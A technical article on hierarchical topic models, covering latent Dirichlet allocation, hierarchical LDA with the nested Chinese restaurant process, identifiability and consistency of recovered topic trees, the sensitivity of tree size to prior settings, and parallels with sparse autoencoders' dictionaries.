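# Hierarchical topic models, anchor words and the recovery of nested features

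## Topic models, sparse dictionaries and what it means to recover a tree

A topic model is a statistical model of a document collection in which a limited number of recurring themes account for the words of every document. Researchers fit such models to newspaper archives, scientific abstracts and other collections too large to read, usually to browse them or to trace a subject over time. The input is a count of how often each word of a fixed vocabulary appears in each document. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For example, a soccer topic gives high probability to "goal" and "pitch" and almost none to "mortgage".

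A hierarchical topic model also arranges the topics, with general ones above specific ones. The smallest useful case has three topics, with soccer and hockey below sports. When every topic except the topmost has exactly one parent, the arrangement is a topic tree. Similar nesting occurs inside language models, which turn each piece of text into long vectors of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of those directions correspond to broad concepts and others to special cases of them. In both fields, a fitted hierarchy can be trusted only to the extent that there is reason to think a different one would not have explained the data equally well.

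### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Most hierarchical models extend a flat one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which the topics have no relation to each other. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, defined it by a story about how a document could arise, given K topics:

1. Draw the document's length from a Poisson distribution. (Nothing else depends on this choice.)
2. Draw the document's topic proportions, K nonnegative numbers that sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameters determine whether a typical document concentrates on a few topics or spreads over many.
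3. For each word position, pick a topic at random according to those proportions, then pick a word at random from that topic.

Fitting the model means inferring from the words which topics and proportions probably produced them. The third step separates LDA from ordinary clustering. A clustering model picks one topic per document and draws every word from it, whereas LDA picks a topic separately for each word, so an article can be half about sports and half about politics.

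Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles. One topic had "new", "film", "show", "music" and "movie" as its top words. The researchers labelled it "Arts", since the model produces only a distribution over words. They then took an article from outside the training set, about a foundation's gifts to Lincoln Center and other New York arts institutions, and found that four topics stood out in it. The article also showed a drawback of ignoring word order. The model could assign the words in "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several topics, even though readers treat the name as a single unit.

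### One table of frequencies, many sets of topics

LDA and its relatives share a compact matrix form, given here in the notation of Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*. Let A be a table with one column per topic, holding that topic's word probabilities, and let W be a table with one column per document, holding that document's topic proportions. The expected word frequencies of all documents are then

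$$\Omega = AW.$$

We do not observe Ω directly. A document of 100 words gives us 100 draws from its column of Ω. But if we knew Ω exactly, would that determine A and W?

It would not. Take a vocabulary of three words, "team", "pitch" and "puck" (the rows below, in that order), and three documents. Then

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{A}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.5&0.75\end{pmatrix}}_{W}
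=
\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.375&0.25&0.125\\0.125&0.25&0.375\end{pmatrix}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.375&0.125\\0.125&0.375\end{pmatrix}}_{A'}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}}_{W'}.
$$

On the left, soccer and hockey are clean topics, and every document mixes them. On the right, the topics are blends, "mostly soccer" and "mostly hockey", and the first and third documents each contain only one of them. The expected frequencies on the two sides are the same in every entry.

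Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, describe where such alternatives come from. If the number of topics equals the rank of Ω (the number of linearly independent columns), every other solution has the form A′ = AQ and W′ = Q⁻¹W for some invertible matrix Q. In the example, Q has 0.75 on its diagonal and 0.25 off it. The choice of Q is limited because neither A′ nor W′ may contain negative numbers. If the data also included a document wholly about soccer, with proportions (1, 0), this Q would turn them into (1.5, −0.5), so the blended topics would no longer be a valid solution.

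Geometrically, each document is a point in the space of word distributions, and the topics are the corners of a shape that must enclose all the points. Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, use this geometry to explain why the corners are generally not unique. Here the shape is a line segment with three documents on it, and its two ends can slide outwards until some word probability reaches zero, so there are infinitely many solutions.

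Some further assumption has to choose among them, and different assumptions choose differently. One option is to require that every topic have an anchor word, a word with positive probability in that topic and in no other. In the example "pitch" and "puck" then force the clean topics on the left. Another is to prefer the smallest enclosing shape, the principle that Chen and colleagues adopt, and on these three documents it selects the blends on the right. If soccer and hockey really were the sources, the second rule would return the wrong topics with complete regularity. (Chen and colleagues know this, of course, and prove their result for collections whose documents are well enough spread out among the topics.)

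LDA's Dirichlet distribution makes its topics easier to recover. Chen and colleagues note that if the topic proportions come from a known distribution that reaches every possible mixture, very mild conditions suffice to recover the topics, for instance that no topic be a linear combination of the others. With enough documents, some will lie arbitrarily close to each end of the segment, so the ends cannot move inwards, and the known density of documents along the segment stops the ends from moving outwards. This argument only works if one knows how topic proportions are distributed across documents.

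### Two kinds of parent

Requiring that no topic be a combination of the others seems harmless in a flat model. In a tree, it may not be, depending on what a parent topic is, which can be defined in two quite different ways.

Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007), in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, presented hierarchical LDA, a model in which each document takes its words from the topics on one path down a tree. They distinguished it from the older technique of hierarchical clustering, which starts from single data points and repeatedly merges similar ones, so a parent cluster summarises everything beneath it and has the same prominent words as its children. In hierarchical LDA, they wrote, "the internal nodes are not summaries of their children". A parent holds the terminology shared by the documents below it, and the children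 hold what is left. In the tree they fitted to 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, the root took words like "the" and "of", leaving the topics under it to cover areas of computer science.

With the three-word vocabulary the two kinds of parent look like this.

| Word | Shared-vocabulary tree: sports | soccer | hockey | Summary tree: sports | soccer | hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
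| team | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pitch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

A shared-vocabulary parent takes "team" away from soccer and hockey. A summary parent leaves it with them and is simply their average.

The summary parent violates the condition above. Its column in A is half the soccer column plus half the hockey column, so a document wholly about sports and a document split evenly between soccer and hockey have identical expected word frequencies. The two can't be distinguished by their words, however long the documents are. A summary parent can still be a useful label for a group of topics, but word counts can't show whether it is a separate source of words.

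The shared-vocabulary parent avoids this difficulty, but the resulting tree can be hard to distinguish from a pair of flat topics. The three documents in the example fit the tree exactly if each puts weight 0.5 on sports and divides the rest between soccer and hockey. (This requires that a document may mix siblings, which hierarchical LDA forbids.) For any two flat topics that overlap, one can move the overlap into a parent, rescale the remainders, and reproduce the same word frequencies. The tree and the flat pair can be distinguished only when the parent's share varies independently of the children. For example, a document in which "team" makes up 80 per cent of the words would fit the tree but not the flat pair, since both flat topics put "team" at 50 per cent and no mixture of them can exceed that.

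Even then, a flat model with three topics would fit. In W, sports appears with soccer in some documents and with hockey in others, while soccer and hockey rarely appear together. This pattern makes sports their parent rather than a third topic at the same level. Evidence for a tree therefore comes largely from which topics co-occur, and little of it comes from lists of top words.

### Sparse dictionaries in the same notation

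An SAE has nearly the same algebra. Let x be one activation vector. The SAE approximates it as

$$x \approx Da, \qquad a \ge 0 \text{ with few nonzero entries},$$

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and the entries of a say how strongly each one is present. One column of D together with its entry in a is a latent. D plays the part of A, and a plays the part of one document's column of W. A small network, the encoder, computes a from x in a single pass. In the standard version, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, training minimises

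$$\|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1,$$

the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most entries of a to zero. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest activations.

Recovery differs from the topic-model case because the entries of D are real numbers of either sign, whereas the entries of A are probabilities. Two directions can therefore partly cancel, and the argument that used a negative entry to rule out the blended topics now constrains only a.

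The activations also need not sum to one. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) account for this by adding a strength variable to an LDA-like model of vectors. The topic proportions still sum to one, and the strength scales the whole mixture. If the scale of each direction is unconstrained, doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so SAE training usually fixes every direction at length one.

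The third and deepest difference is that an SAE has more latents than x has dimensions, whereas a topic model has far fewer topics than words. For example, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 directions on activations with 768 dimensions, allowing 40 active latents at a time. The rank can then never equal the number of latents, so a matrix Q no longer describes all the alternatives. Even knowing D exactly may not determine a. Suppose the dictionary holds a sports direction s and a soccer direction c, at right angles and of length one, and also their normalised sum (s + c)/√2. The vector s + c then has two exact codes. One uses s and c with activation 1 each, for a penalty of 2. The other uses the combined direction alone, for a penalty of about 1.41. Sparsity favours the second code, which leaves the sports latent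 inactive on a soccer sentence. The resulting failure is called feature absorption.

### Four questions about recovery

"Recovering" topics, features or a tree can mean several things, and a method that succeeds in one sense often fails in another.

Identifiability is a property of the model alone. Parameters are identifiable if only one setting of them, up to relabelling the topics, could have produced the distribution of the data. The parameters in the three-document example are not identifiable, and no amount of extra text generated with the same proportions would change that. In some models, the topics can be identified but the structure that joins them cannot. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) give an example in *Learning Topic Models*. In pachinko allocation, a family of models in which a network above the topics determines which of them occur together, two different sets of parameters can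 generate exactly the same distribution of topic proportions. Their method, which relies on anchor words, still learns the topics.

An estimator is consistent if its output approaches the true parameters as the data grow. Consistency requires identifiability, and a claim of consistency must also specify which data grow. Arora and colleagues consider a growing number of documents of fixed length, perhaps 100 words each. No estimator can converge to W in that setting, even if the true topics are known, because 100 words give only a rough estimate of a document's topic proportions and other documents do not improve it. Their estimator does converge to A, which is the same for every document. The assumptions also affect the rate of convergence. With anchor words, the known error bounds shrink roughly as one over the square root of the total number of words in the collection. Under the weaker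 conditions of Chen and colleagues, the bound improves with the length of each document but not with the number of documents.

Neither property guarantees that a computer can find the answer in reasonable time. Arora and colleagues proved that finding the topics with the highest likelihood is NP-hard even for two topics, so no fast method works on every input unless P = NP. Their proof turns a graph into a corpus, with a word for each node and a two-word document for each edge. Finding the best pair of topics then means splitting the nodes into equal halves while cutting as few edges as possible, a problem already known to be hard. This result concerns the worst case, and real corpora may be easier. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012) presents a method that uses anchor words to be both fast and provably correct. Without such structure, practitioners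 use iterative methods that converge to a local optimum. Ke and colleagues warn that one popular method of this kind may reach an optimum other than the intended A and W.

SAE research often treats these questions as one, partly because nobody knows the true directions inside a language model. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability in measurable terms, as whether two independent training runs on the same data distribution, with unlimited data, would yield nearly the same dictionary and codes. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for finding a true dictionary, because a procedure can reach the same wrong answer every time, as the smallest-shape rule did with soccer and hockey.

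Current SAEs often fail even this weaker test. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the random seed changes. Nelson and colleagues matched the directions from pairs of runs of TopK SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would be identical). Although the dictionaries were similar, the codes differed, and only about 40 per cent of the latents active on an input in either run were active in both.

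They tried to fix this by combining signed activations, a penalty that keeps jointly active directions close to perpendicular, and a more powerful encoder. On artificial data generated from a random dictionary, agreement between runs became almost perfect, at 0.999 for directions and 0.997 for active latents. On Pythia, the same design reconstructed activations better than the plain TopK SAE but agreed slightly less from run to run. The researchers blame optimisation, the third of the problems above. That may well be right, but their comparison doesn't rule out another explanation. The artificial vectors were constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that structure.

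A fourth question is whether the data came from such a model at all, which theorems about the first three assume. Laurberg and colleagues note that the existence of other factorisations matters to someone who believes the parts correspond to something real, but need not matter to someone who uses the factorisation as a convenient description. Blei and colleagues took the more modest view in a footnote to the LDA paper, where they "make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words.

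A program for hierarchical LDA will fit a tree to any corpus, including one generated by flat LDA, so a fitted tree doesn't show that the corpus is hierarchical, though it is easy to read it that way. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan also caution that the settings chosen beforehand affect the tree's size and shape.

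## Hierarchical LDA: inferring a topic tree from documents

Topic trees can take far too many shapes to fit each one and compare the results. Hierarchical LDA (hLDA) treats the tree as another unknown in the model. It uses the nested Chinese restaurant process to assign a prior probability to every possible tree, then updates these probabilities using the words in the documents.

### Seating documents at tables

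The Chinese restaurant process divides items into groups at random without fixing the number of groups beforehand. Blei, Griffiths and colleagues (2003), in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, the paper that first presented hLDA, trace the name to the probabilists Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins, who had noticed the apparently infinite seating of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. Customers enter one at a time, and the first sits at the first table. When customer n arrives and finds nᵢ people at table i,

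$$P(\text{table } i)=\frac{n_i}{\gamma+n-1},\qquad P(\text{new table})=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n-1}.$$

A larger γ makes new tables more likely.

Suppose γ = 1 and there are four customers. If the second joins the first (probability 1/2), the third opens a new table (1/3) and the fourth joins the first two (2/4), the seating has probability 1/12. If instead the third joins the first two (2/3) and the fourth sits alone (1/4), the probability is again 1/12. The probability of a seating depends on the sizes of the groups and not on the order of arrival. This property is called exchangeability, and it matters when fitting the model. Large tables attract more customers, and new tables appear less and less often. With γ = 1, the expected number of occupied tables is about 5 after 100 customers and 7 after 536.

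A city full of such restaurants can define a tree. Each table has a card naming another restaurant, and no two cards name the same one. A visitor takes a table in the root restaurant on the first evening, goes to the restaurant named on that table's card the next evening, and so on. Seating follows the same rule in every restaurant, but depends only on that restaurant's earlier visitors. Each visitor traces a path, and the paths together form the tree.

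In hLDA, the visitors are documents and the restaurants are topics. Suppose γ = 1 and four documents have already taken paths through a three-level tree. Three went from the root to sports, where two continued to soccer and one to hockey. The fourth went from the root to finance and then to mortgages. A fifth document has six possible paths.

| Path below the root | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
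| sports, soccer | 3/5 × 2/4 | 0.30 |
| sports, hockey | 3/5 × 1/4 | 0.15 |
| sports, new topic | 3/5 × 1/4 | 0.15 |
| finance, mortgages | 1/5 × 1/2 | 0.10 |
| finance, new topic | 1/5 × 1/2 | 0.10 |
| new topic, new topic | 1/5 | 0.20 |

(The labels are for the reader's convenience, since the process so far knows nothing about words.)

### From a path to a document

The full generative process of hLDA has four steps:

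1. For every node of the tree, draw a topic from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter η. A small η produces topics that concentrate on few words.
2. For each document, draw a path from the nested Chinese restaurant process.
3. Draw the document's level proportions, which determine how much of it comes from each level of the path.
4. For each word position, pick a level according to those proportions, then pick a word from the topic at that level of the path.

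The level proportions come from breaking a stick of length one. The root gets a random fraction V₁ of the stick, the second level gets a fraction V₂ of what is left, and so on:

$$\theta_k=V_k\prod_{j<k}(1-V_j),\qquad V_k\sim\text{Beta}\big(m\pi,\,(1-m)\pi\big).$$

Here m is the average fraction, and π controls how closely documents match it. For their journal corpora, Blei and colleagues used m = 0.5 and π = 100, which puts the root's share of a document between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 per cent of the time. They also limited the tree to three levels, so the third level received whatever the first two left.

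These steps don't require a parent topic to be more general than its children. General topics tend to end up near the root because every path includes the root, which supplies a large share of the words in every document. The root topic therefore explains the corpus best if it favours words that are useful in all documents. Likewise, the sports topic does best if it favours words that are useful throughout its branch. The model confines each document to one path. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, by Paisley, Wang and colleagues, relaxes this restriction by letting each word follow its own path.

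### The two sampling steps

Fitting the model reverses this process by inferring the tree from the words. The posterior, the distribution over trees and assignments given the words, has no closed form. Blei and colleagues approximate it by Gibbs sampling, which starts from some assignment and repeatedly redraws one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others. They integrate out the topics and the level proportions, which leaves only the level of each word and the path of each document to sample.

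To redraw the level of a word w, the sampler sets that word aside and computes, for each level k,

$$P(z=k)\;\propto\;\frac{m\pi+N_k}{\pi+N_{\ge k}}\prod_{j<k}\frac{(1-m)\pi+N_{>j}}{\pi+N_{\ge j}}\;\times\;\frac{n_w+\eta}{n+V\eta}.$$

N counts the document's other words at the levels in the subscript. In the last fraction, n is the number of words currently in the topic at level k of the path, n_w is how many of them are w, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Everything before the multiplication sign measures how much this document uses the level, and the last fraction measures how well the word fits the topic there. (At the lowest level of a truncated tree, the leading fraction is 1.)

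For example, suppose a document on the soccer path has ten other words, six assigned to the root, three to sports and one to soccer. Let m = 0.5, π = 2, η = 0.1 and V = 100. Suppose "pitch" accounts for 2 of the 1,000 words in the root topic, none of the 300 in sports and 40 of the 400 in soccer.

| Level | Use of the level | Fit of "pitch" | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | 0.583 | 0.0021 | 0.08 |
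| sports | 0.278 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| soccer | 0.139 | 0.0978 | 0.91 |

The document uses the soccer level least, but "pitch" fits that topic so much better that it will probably land there.

The other step redraws a document's path while holding the levels of its words fixed:

$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{rest})\;\propto\;P(\text{path}\mid\text{other paths})\times P(\text{words}\mid\text{path, levels, other documents}).$$

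Because documents are exchangeable, the sampler can remove the document and treat it as the last to arrive. The first factor is then a number like those in the six-row table. For the second factor, the sampler scores the words at each level against the candidate path's topic at that level, using the Dirichlet prior alone if the topic is new. It draws the whole path at once because the choice at one level determines which topics are available at the next. These draws also change the shape of the tree, since a document that takes a new path adds a branch, and a branch disappears when its last document leaves.

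Blei and colleagues report the most probable state that the sampler visits. For the computer science abstracts, they ran 10,000 iterations and discarded the first 2,000. The sampler converges to the posterior in the limit, but there is no general result for how long that takes.

### Trees with a known answer

To check the method, Blei and colleagues generated ten corpora from hLDA itself. Each had 100 documents of 250 words, a vocabulary of 100 and its own three-level tree. The sampler recovered eight of the ten trees exactly. In one of the remaining corpora it misplaced a single path, and in the other it found a tree with a higher posterior probability than the true one. A perfect search would have made the second error too, because 100 documents were too few to favour the true tree.

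The topics in this test were unusually easy to separate. With η = 0.005, two words drawn from the same topic are identical about 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1 per cent for words drawn from different topics. One or two words therefore make up most of a typical topic, and most topics had something close to an anchor word. Blei and colleagues warn that one can't always expect to recover the exact tree, and that trees will be harder to identify where topics resemble each other or where words have several meanings.

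A larger test in the 2003 paper supports the warning. Blei and colleagues took five fixed trees and generated 50 corpora from each. Each corpus again had 100 documents and a vocabulary of 100 words, but each document had 1,000 words. The topics were less sparse (η = 0.1), so two words drawn from the same topic matched only about 10 per cent of the time. They restarted the sampler 25 times and kept the best run to reduce the risk of a poor local optimum.

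| Second-level topics | Leaves | Exact tree | One leaf wrong | Two leaves wrong | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 70% | 14% | 4% | 12% |
| 4 (6, 6, 5, 5 leaves) | 22 | 48% | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| 4 (6, 6, 6, 4 leaves) | 22 | 52% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 (7, 6, 5, 5, 4 leaves) | 27 | 30% | 40% | 16% | 14% |
| 5 (6, 5, 5, 5, 4 leaves) | 25 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 12% |

Exactly half of the 250 trees came out right, even though the documents were four times as long as in the ten-corpus test. Most of the failures were small, and no tree was off by more than three nodes. Sparsity may not fully explain the lower success rate, since these trees also had only about four to six documents per leaf.

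### Trees fitted to journals

Real abstracts come without a true tree. Blei and colleagues fitted three collections, with the following results.

| Journal | Abstracts | Vocabulary | Topics in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | 1,539 | 25 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | 1,971 | 52 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 12,913 | 7,200 | 56 |

The second level of the computer science tree separated databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the level below networking separated verification from queuing. The second level of the psychology tree divided behavioural, social and cognitive psychology. The third collection split into groups such as neuroscience, immunology and population genetics. The sampler found these sensible divisions without titles or keywords. The numbers of topics are less trustworthy, because the researchers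 lowered γ for the largest collection to keep the tree at a reasonable size.

They also compared hLDA with flat LDA on the computer science abstracts by holding out some abstracts during fitting and computing the probability each fitted model assigned to them. This time they allowed hLDA trees of unlimited depth and inferred the parameters instead of fixing them. The most probable trees had around 140 topics, compared with 25 in the three-level analysis of the same 536 abstracts. They then fitted LDA with various numbers of topics around 140, and hLDA predicted the held-out abstracts better than LDA did with any of those numbers.

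That is evidence for some useful structure, but the comparison's authors acknowledge that they chose the range of topic numbers to favour hLDA. They expect LDA to do better on large corpora if it can have as many topics as it needs, because an LDA document can combine any topics. It is also unclear how much of hLDA's advantage came from the tree. The LDA topics were full of words like "the" and "of", which hLDA can store once, at the root. Comparing hLDA with a flat model that had one additional topic shared by every document would have shown whether the lower branches also improve prediction.

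### What larger corpora revealed

Local optima were already a problem at this scale. In *Variational Inference for the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process*, Wang and Blei restarted the Gibbs sampler 200 times on the same journals. They also tried variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and grew, pruned and merged branches during the fitting. This method found a 30-node tree in the computer science abstracts, with topics much like the earlier ones. It predicted held-out abstracts slightly worse than Gibbs sampling on all three journals.

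Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*, explain why samplers get stuck more easily in trees than in flat models. Suppose a sampler has wrongly merged two topics. In a flat model, it can open a new topic and gradually move the right documents over. In a tree, the merged topic may already have subtopics, so the sampler has to create a sibling topic and move some of the subtopics to it, which it can hardly do by changing one document's path at a time.

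A document's path and its word levels also make each other hard to change. Once a document is on a path, its words settle into the levels that suit that path. A better path may then get a worse score, because the sampler evaluates it with the levels chosen for the old one. The sampler draws the path at random, but the log-probabilities of a document's words under two paths can differ by hundreds, so the draw is almost deterministic. The prior has little effect on differences that large. Even the γ of 10⁻⁴⁰ that Chen and colleagues used in one experiment penalises a new branch by only about 92 on the same scale.

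Their remedy is to ignore the current levels for the first few dozen iterations and score each path by averaging over random allocations of the words to levels. Running more of these initial iterations made the fitted model better at predicting hidden words. They also cut the time for a run on 3,000 *New York Times* articles from 70 minutes with the earlier public program to 38 seconds. More efficient arithmetic alone cut it to 87 seconds. The rest of the gain came from holding the word distributions of large topics fixed within each round, so that only the small, fast-changing topics needed the slower calculation described above. With 50 machines, they fitted a five-level tree of 1,722 topics to 131 million web pages in seven hours. The parts of the tree they show look plausible. For example, "ferry" and "diving" sit under islands, which sits under travel.

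The size of such a tree is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that runs with identical settings produce different numbers of topics, so they compared algorithms across a range of tree sizes. They tuned γ to get a tree of about 500 topics for 293,000 *New York Times* articles. In that tree, 427 topics covered 99.7 per cent of the articles, and the other seventy or so had fewer than 64 articles each. These small topics may include both real but rare subjects and superfluous topics.

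### Why more documents may not settle the number of topics

The simulations show that hLDA usually recovers the tree, or comes close, when hLDA generated the documents and the topics are distinct. Outside those conditions, recovery is not guaranteed, and in the simplest special case there is a proof that part of the answer can stay wrong however much data is available. Chen and colleagues observe that a two-level hLDA whose root supplies almost no words is a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model in which the Chinese restaurant process assigns each document to a single topic.

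Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, studied such mixtures with γ held fixed. They proved that when the data come from a finite number of components, the posterior does not settle on that number as the data grow. This holds for a wide range of component distributions, including the multinomials used for word counts. In their simulations, the fitted clusterings often contained a few tiny extra clusters alongside the real ones.

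The seating rule explains why. With γ = 1, the prior probability that all n documents share one table is 1/n, and the probability that exactly one document sits alone while the rest share a table is 1/(n − 1). For four documents these are 1/4 and 1/3, and they become nearly equal as n grows. The prior therefore never favors a single table over splitting off one document, and the words of one document provide only limited evidence against the split. Miller and Harrison stress that the model can still estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, because the extra clusters may carry almost no weight. The number of clusters, however, is not a reliable estimate of the number of real groups.

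Inferring γ from the data can help. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved that the posterior settles on the right number if γ has a suitable prior and the true components are completely separated, meaning that no data point could have come from two of them. With γ fixed, the posterior fails to settle on the right number even when the components are completely separated. Their theorem concerns points on a line. A comparable condition for documents would be topics with no words in common, which is far stricter than each topic having one anchor word. Blei and colleagues inferred γ when they compared hLDA with LDA, but fixed it for the journal trees they displayed.

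All of these results assume that the components have the right form. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) cites a proof that, in a related model with an explicit prior on the number of components, the estimated number grows without limit when the assumed form is wrong. Real abstracts depart from hLDA's assumptions, if only because many belong on more than one path. If hLDA behaves the same way as the related model, a tree that keeps growing as documents arrive may reflect these wrong assumptions as well as new subjects.

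## How prior settings decide the size of a topic tree and the words at its root

hLDA infers a tree from documents, but a researcher first has to choose η, γ, m and π, or priors for them. Some choices produce a tree several times larger than others do from the same documents. Blei and colleagues suggest that someone exploring a collection might try various settings and keep a tree that meets their needs. That is reasonable for browsing, but it makes the number of topics in such a tree partly the researcher's choice.

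### What each setting does

*Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation* (Mimno, Li and McCallum, 2007) describes γ as a number of imaginary documents on a path that no document has yet taken. Similarly, the prior on words adds η imaginary occurrences of every vocabulary word to each topic, or Vη per topic for a vocabulary of V words. A large η keeps topics smooth, while a small η makes them sparse, so the model needs more topics to cover a corpus.

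Both settings affect whether a document joins an existing leaf or opens a new one. Suppose γ = 1, the vocabulary has 10,000 words, and an existing leaf topic holds N = 1,000 words from 100 documents. A document arrives with ten different words at the leaf level. Two of them occur five times each in the existing topic, and the other eight never occur there. If nᵢ is the count of the document's i-th word in the existing topic, numbering from zero, the odds of a new leaf against the old one are

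$$\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}=\frac{\gamma}{100}\;\prod_{i=0}^{9}\frac{\eta}{V\eta+i}\cdot\frac{N+V\eta+i}{n_i+\eta}.$$

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from the words | 2.6 to 1 for the old leaf | 70,000 to 1 for a new leaf |
| Odds from the seating rule | 100 to 1 for the old leaf | 100 to 1 for the old leaf |
| Combined odds | 260 to 1 for the old leaf | 700 to 1 for a new leaf |

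Cutting η tenfold changes these odds by a factor of about 180,000. Changing γ tenfold would change them only by a factor of ten, because γ enters the calculation once per document and η enters once per word. The larger effect of η comes from the eight unfamiliar words. At η = 0.1, the existing topic has as many imaginary words as real ones, so an unfamiliar word is about half as probable there as in an empty topic. At η = 0.01, the real words outnumber the imaginary ones ten to one, so an unfamiliar word is about one-eleventh as probable there as in an empty topic.

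The level proportions determine how many words enter that comparison. The computer science abstracts that Blei and colleagues analysed averaged about 127 words. With their setting of m = 0.5, about 63 words in a typical abstract come from the root and about 32 from each of the other two levels. With m = 0.25, about 71 would come from the leaf. Blei and colleagues count the level proportions, along with η, among the settings that most influence a tree's size and shape.

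They also set η separately for each level of the journal trees, using 2.0 for the root, 1.0 for the second level and 0.5 for the leaves. They intended the upper topics to have many words and the lower ones fewer. Chen and colleagues likewise halved η from level to level in their experiments on *New York Times* articles. Part of the progression from broad to narrow topics therefore came from the prior. The prior was also strong in the computer science tree. With a vocabulary of 1,539 words, η = 0.5 gives every leaf about 770 imaginary words. If about 20 of the 25 topics were leaves, each had only about 850 real words on average.

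### Two trees from the same abstracts

Mimno and colleagues saw the effect of η when they fitted three-level hLDA trees, using two values of η, to 5,000 abstracts from 11 journals in Medline, a database of biomedical literature.

| η | Upper topics | Leaf topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | about 15 | more than 300 |

They report that η had a much larger effect on the tree than γ did. They explain that existing paths need a fairly strong prior over words to compete with empty new ones, which matches the calculation above. Blei and colleagues had published results with an η of 0.1, while 0.01 was closer to common practice in flat topic models.

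The number of topics was fairly stable for a given setting. Across several runs and cross-validation folds, the trees had 7 to 13 upper topics and 85 to 106 leaves. That variation is too small to explain a change from 100 leaves to 300. A researcher who tried only η = 0.1 could easily conclude that the corpus contained about a hundred specific themes, but would have reached a different number with η = 0.01.

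Repeated runs share their settings, so a bias that comes from the settings appears in every run. They also share most of their data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have three-quarters of their documents in common. Agreement between the runs is evidence that the sampler wasn't producing very different trees each time, which was a risk because it has trouble with local optima. The agreement doesn't show whether a tree should have 100 leaves or 300. Nor does the count of 11 journals, because a journal may cover several subjects and two journals may cover the same one.

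### Letting the data choose

A researcher can give η and the other settings priors and infer them along with the tree, rather than fix them by hand. When Blei and colleagues compared hLDA with LDA, they used a beta prior for m, exponential priors for π and η, and a gamma prior for γ, and added steps to the sampler that propose new values for these settings. These priors have their own parameters, but Blei and colleagues say that the results depend less on those parameters than on fixed values of the original settings.

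The data carry information about η. On the Medline abstracts, Mimno and colleagues found that a flat LDA model had a 2.5 per cent better held-out likelihood with the equivalent setting at 0.1 than at 0.01. Inference would presumably use such differences.

However, the value of η that predicts best depends on the model as well as the corpus. Mimno and colleagues also fitted two versions of a hierarchical model in which topics can have several parents. On the same abstracts, one version worked best with 0.01 and the other with 0.1. An inferred η is therefore the value that best fits the documents under hLDA's assumptions, including its rule that each document follows a single path. If that rule is wrong, the inferred η can shift to compensate, which also changes the number of topics.

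The jump from 25 to about 140 topics on the computer science abstracts suggests that the prior settings may greatly affect the number of topics, although removing the three-level limit may account for part of the increase. Inferring the settings is still better for prediction than picking them arbitrarily, but when the goal is to count themes, it replaces a visible choice with the assumption that hLDA describes the corpus correctly.

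### The number of clusters in the long run

A larger corpus might seem to offer a way out, since data usually overwhelm a prior eventually. The result of Miller and Harrison for a fixed γ shows that this can fail for the number of clusters. More precisely, if the data come from t components, the posterior probability of exactly t clusters stays below some ceiling less than one, however much data arrives. (A component is one of the distributions that generate the data, and a cluster is the set of data points that came from one component.)

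Two conditions are enough. First, the prior must not penalise an additional cluster too heavily, which holds for the Chinese restaurant process at any fixed γ. Second, moving a data point into its own cluster must worsen the fit by at most a constant factor c, for a share of the points that does not shrink to zero as the data grow. Word counts satisfy the second condition.

In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), Miller and Harrison took data from a single normal distribution and fitted a mixture of normals with the correct variance. The posterior probability that there was only one cluster, the correct number, went to zero.

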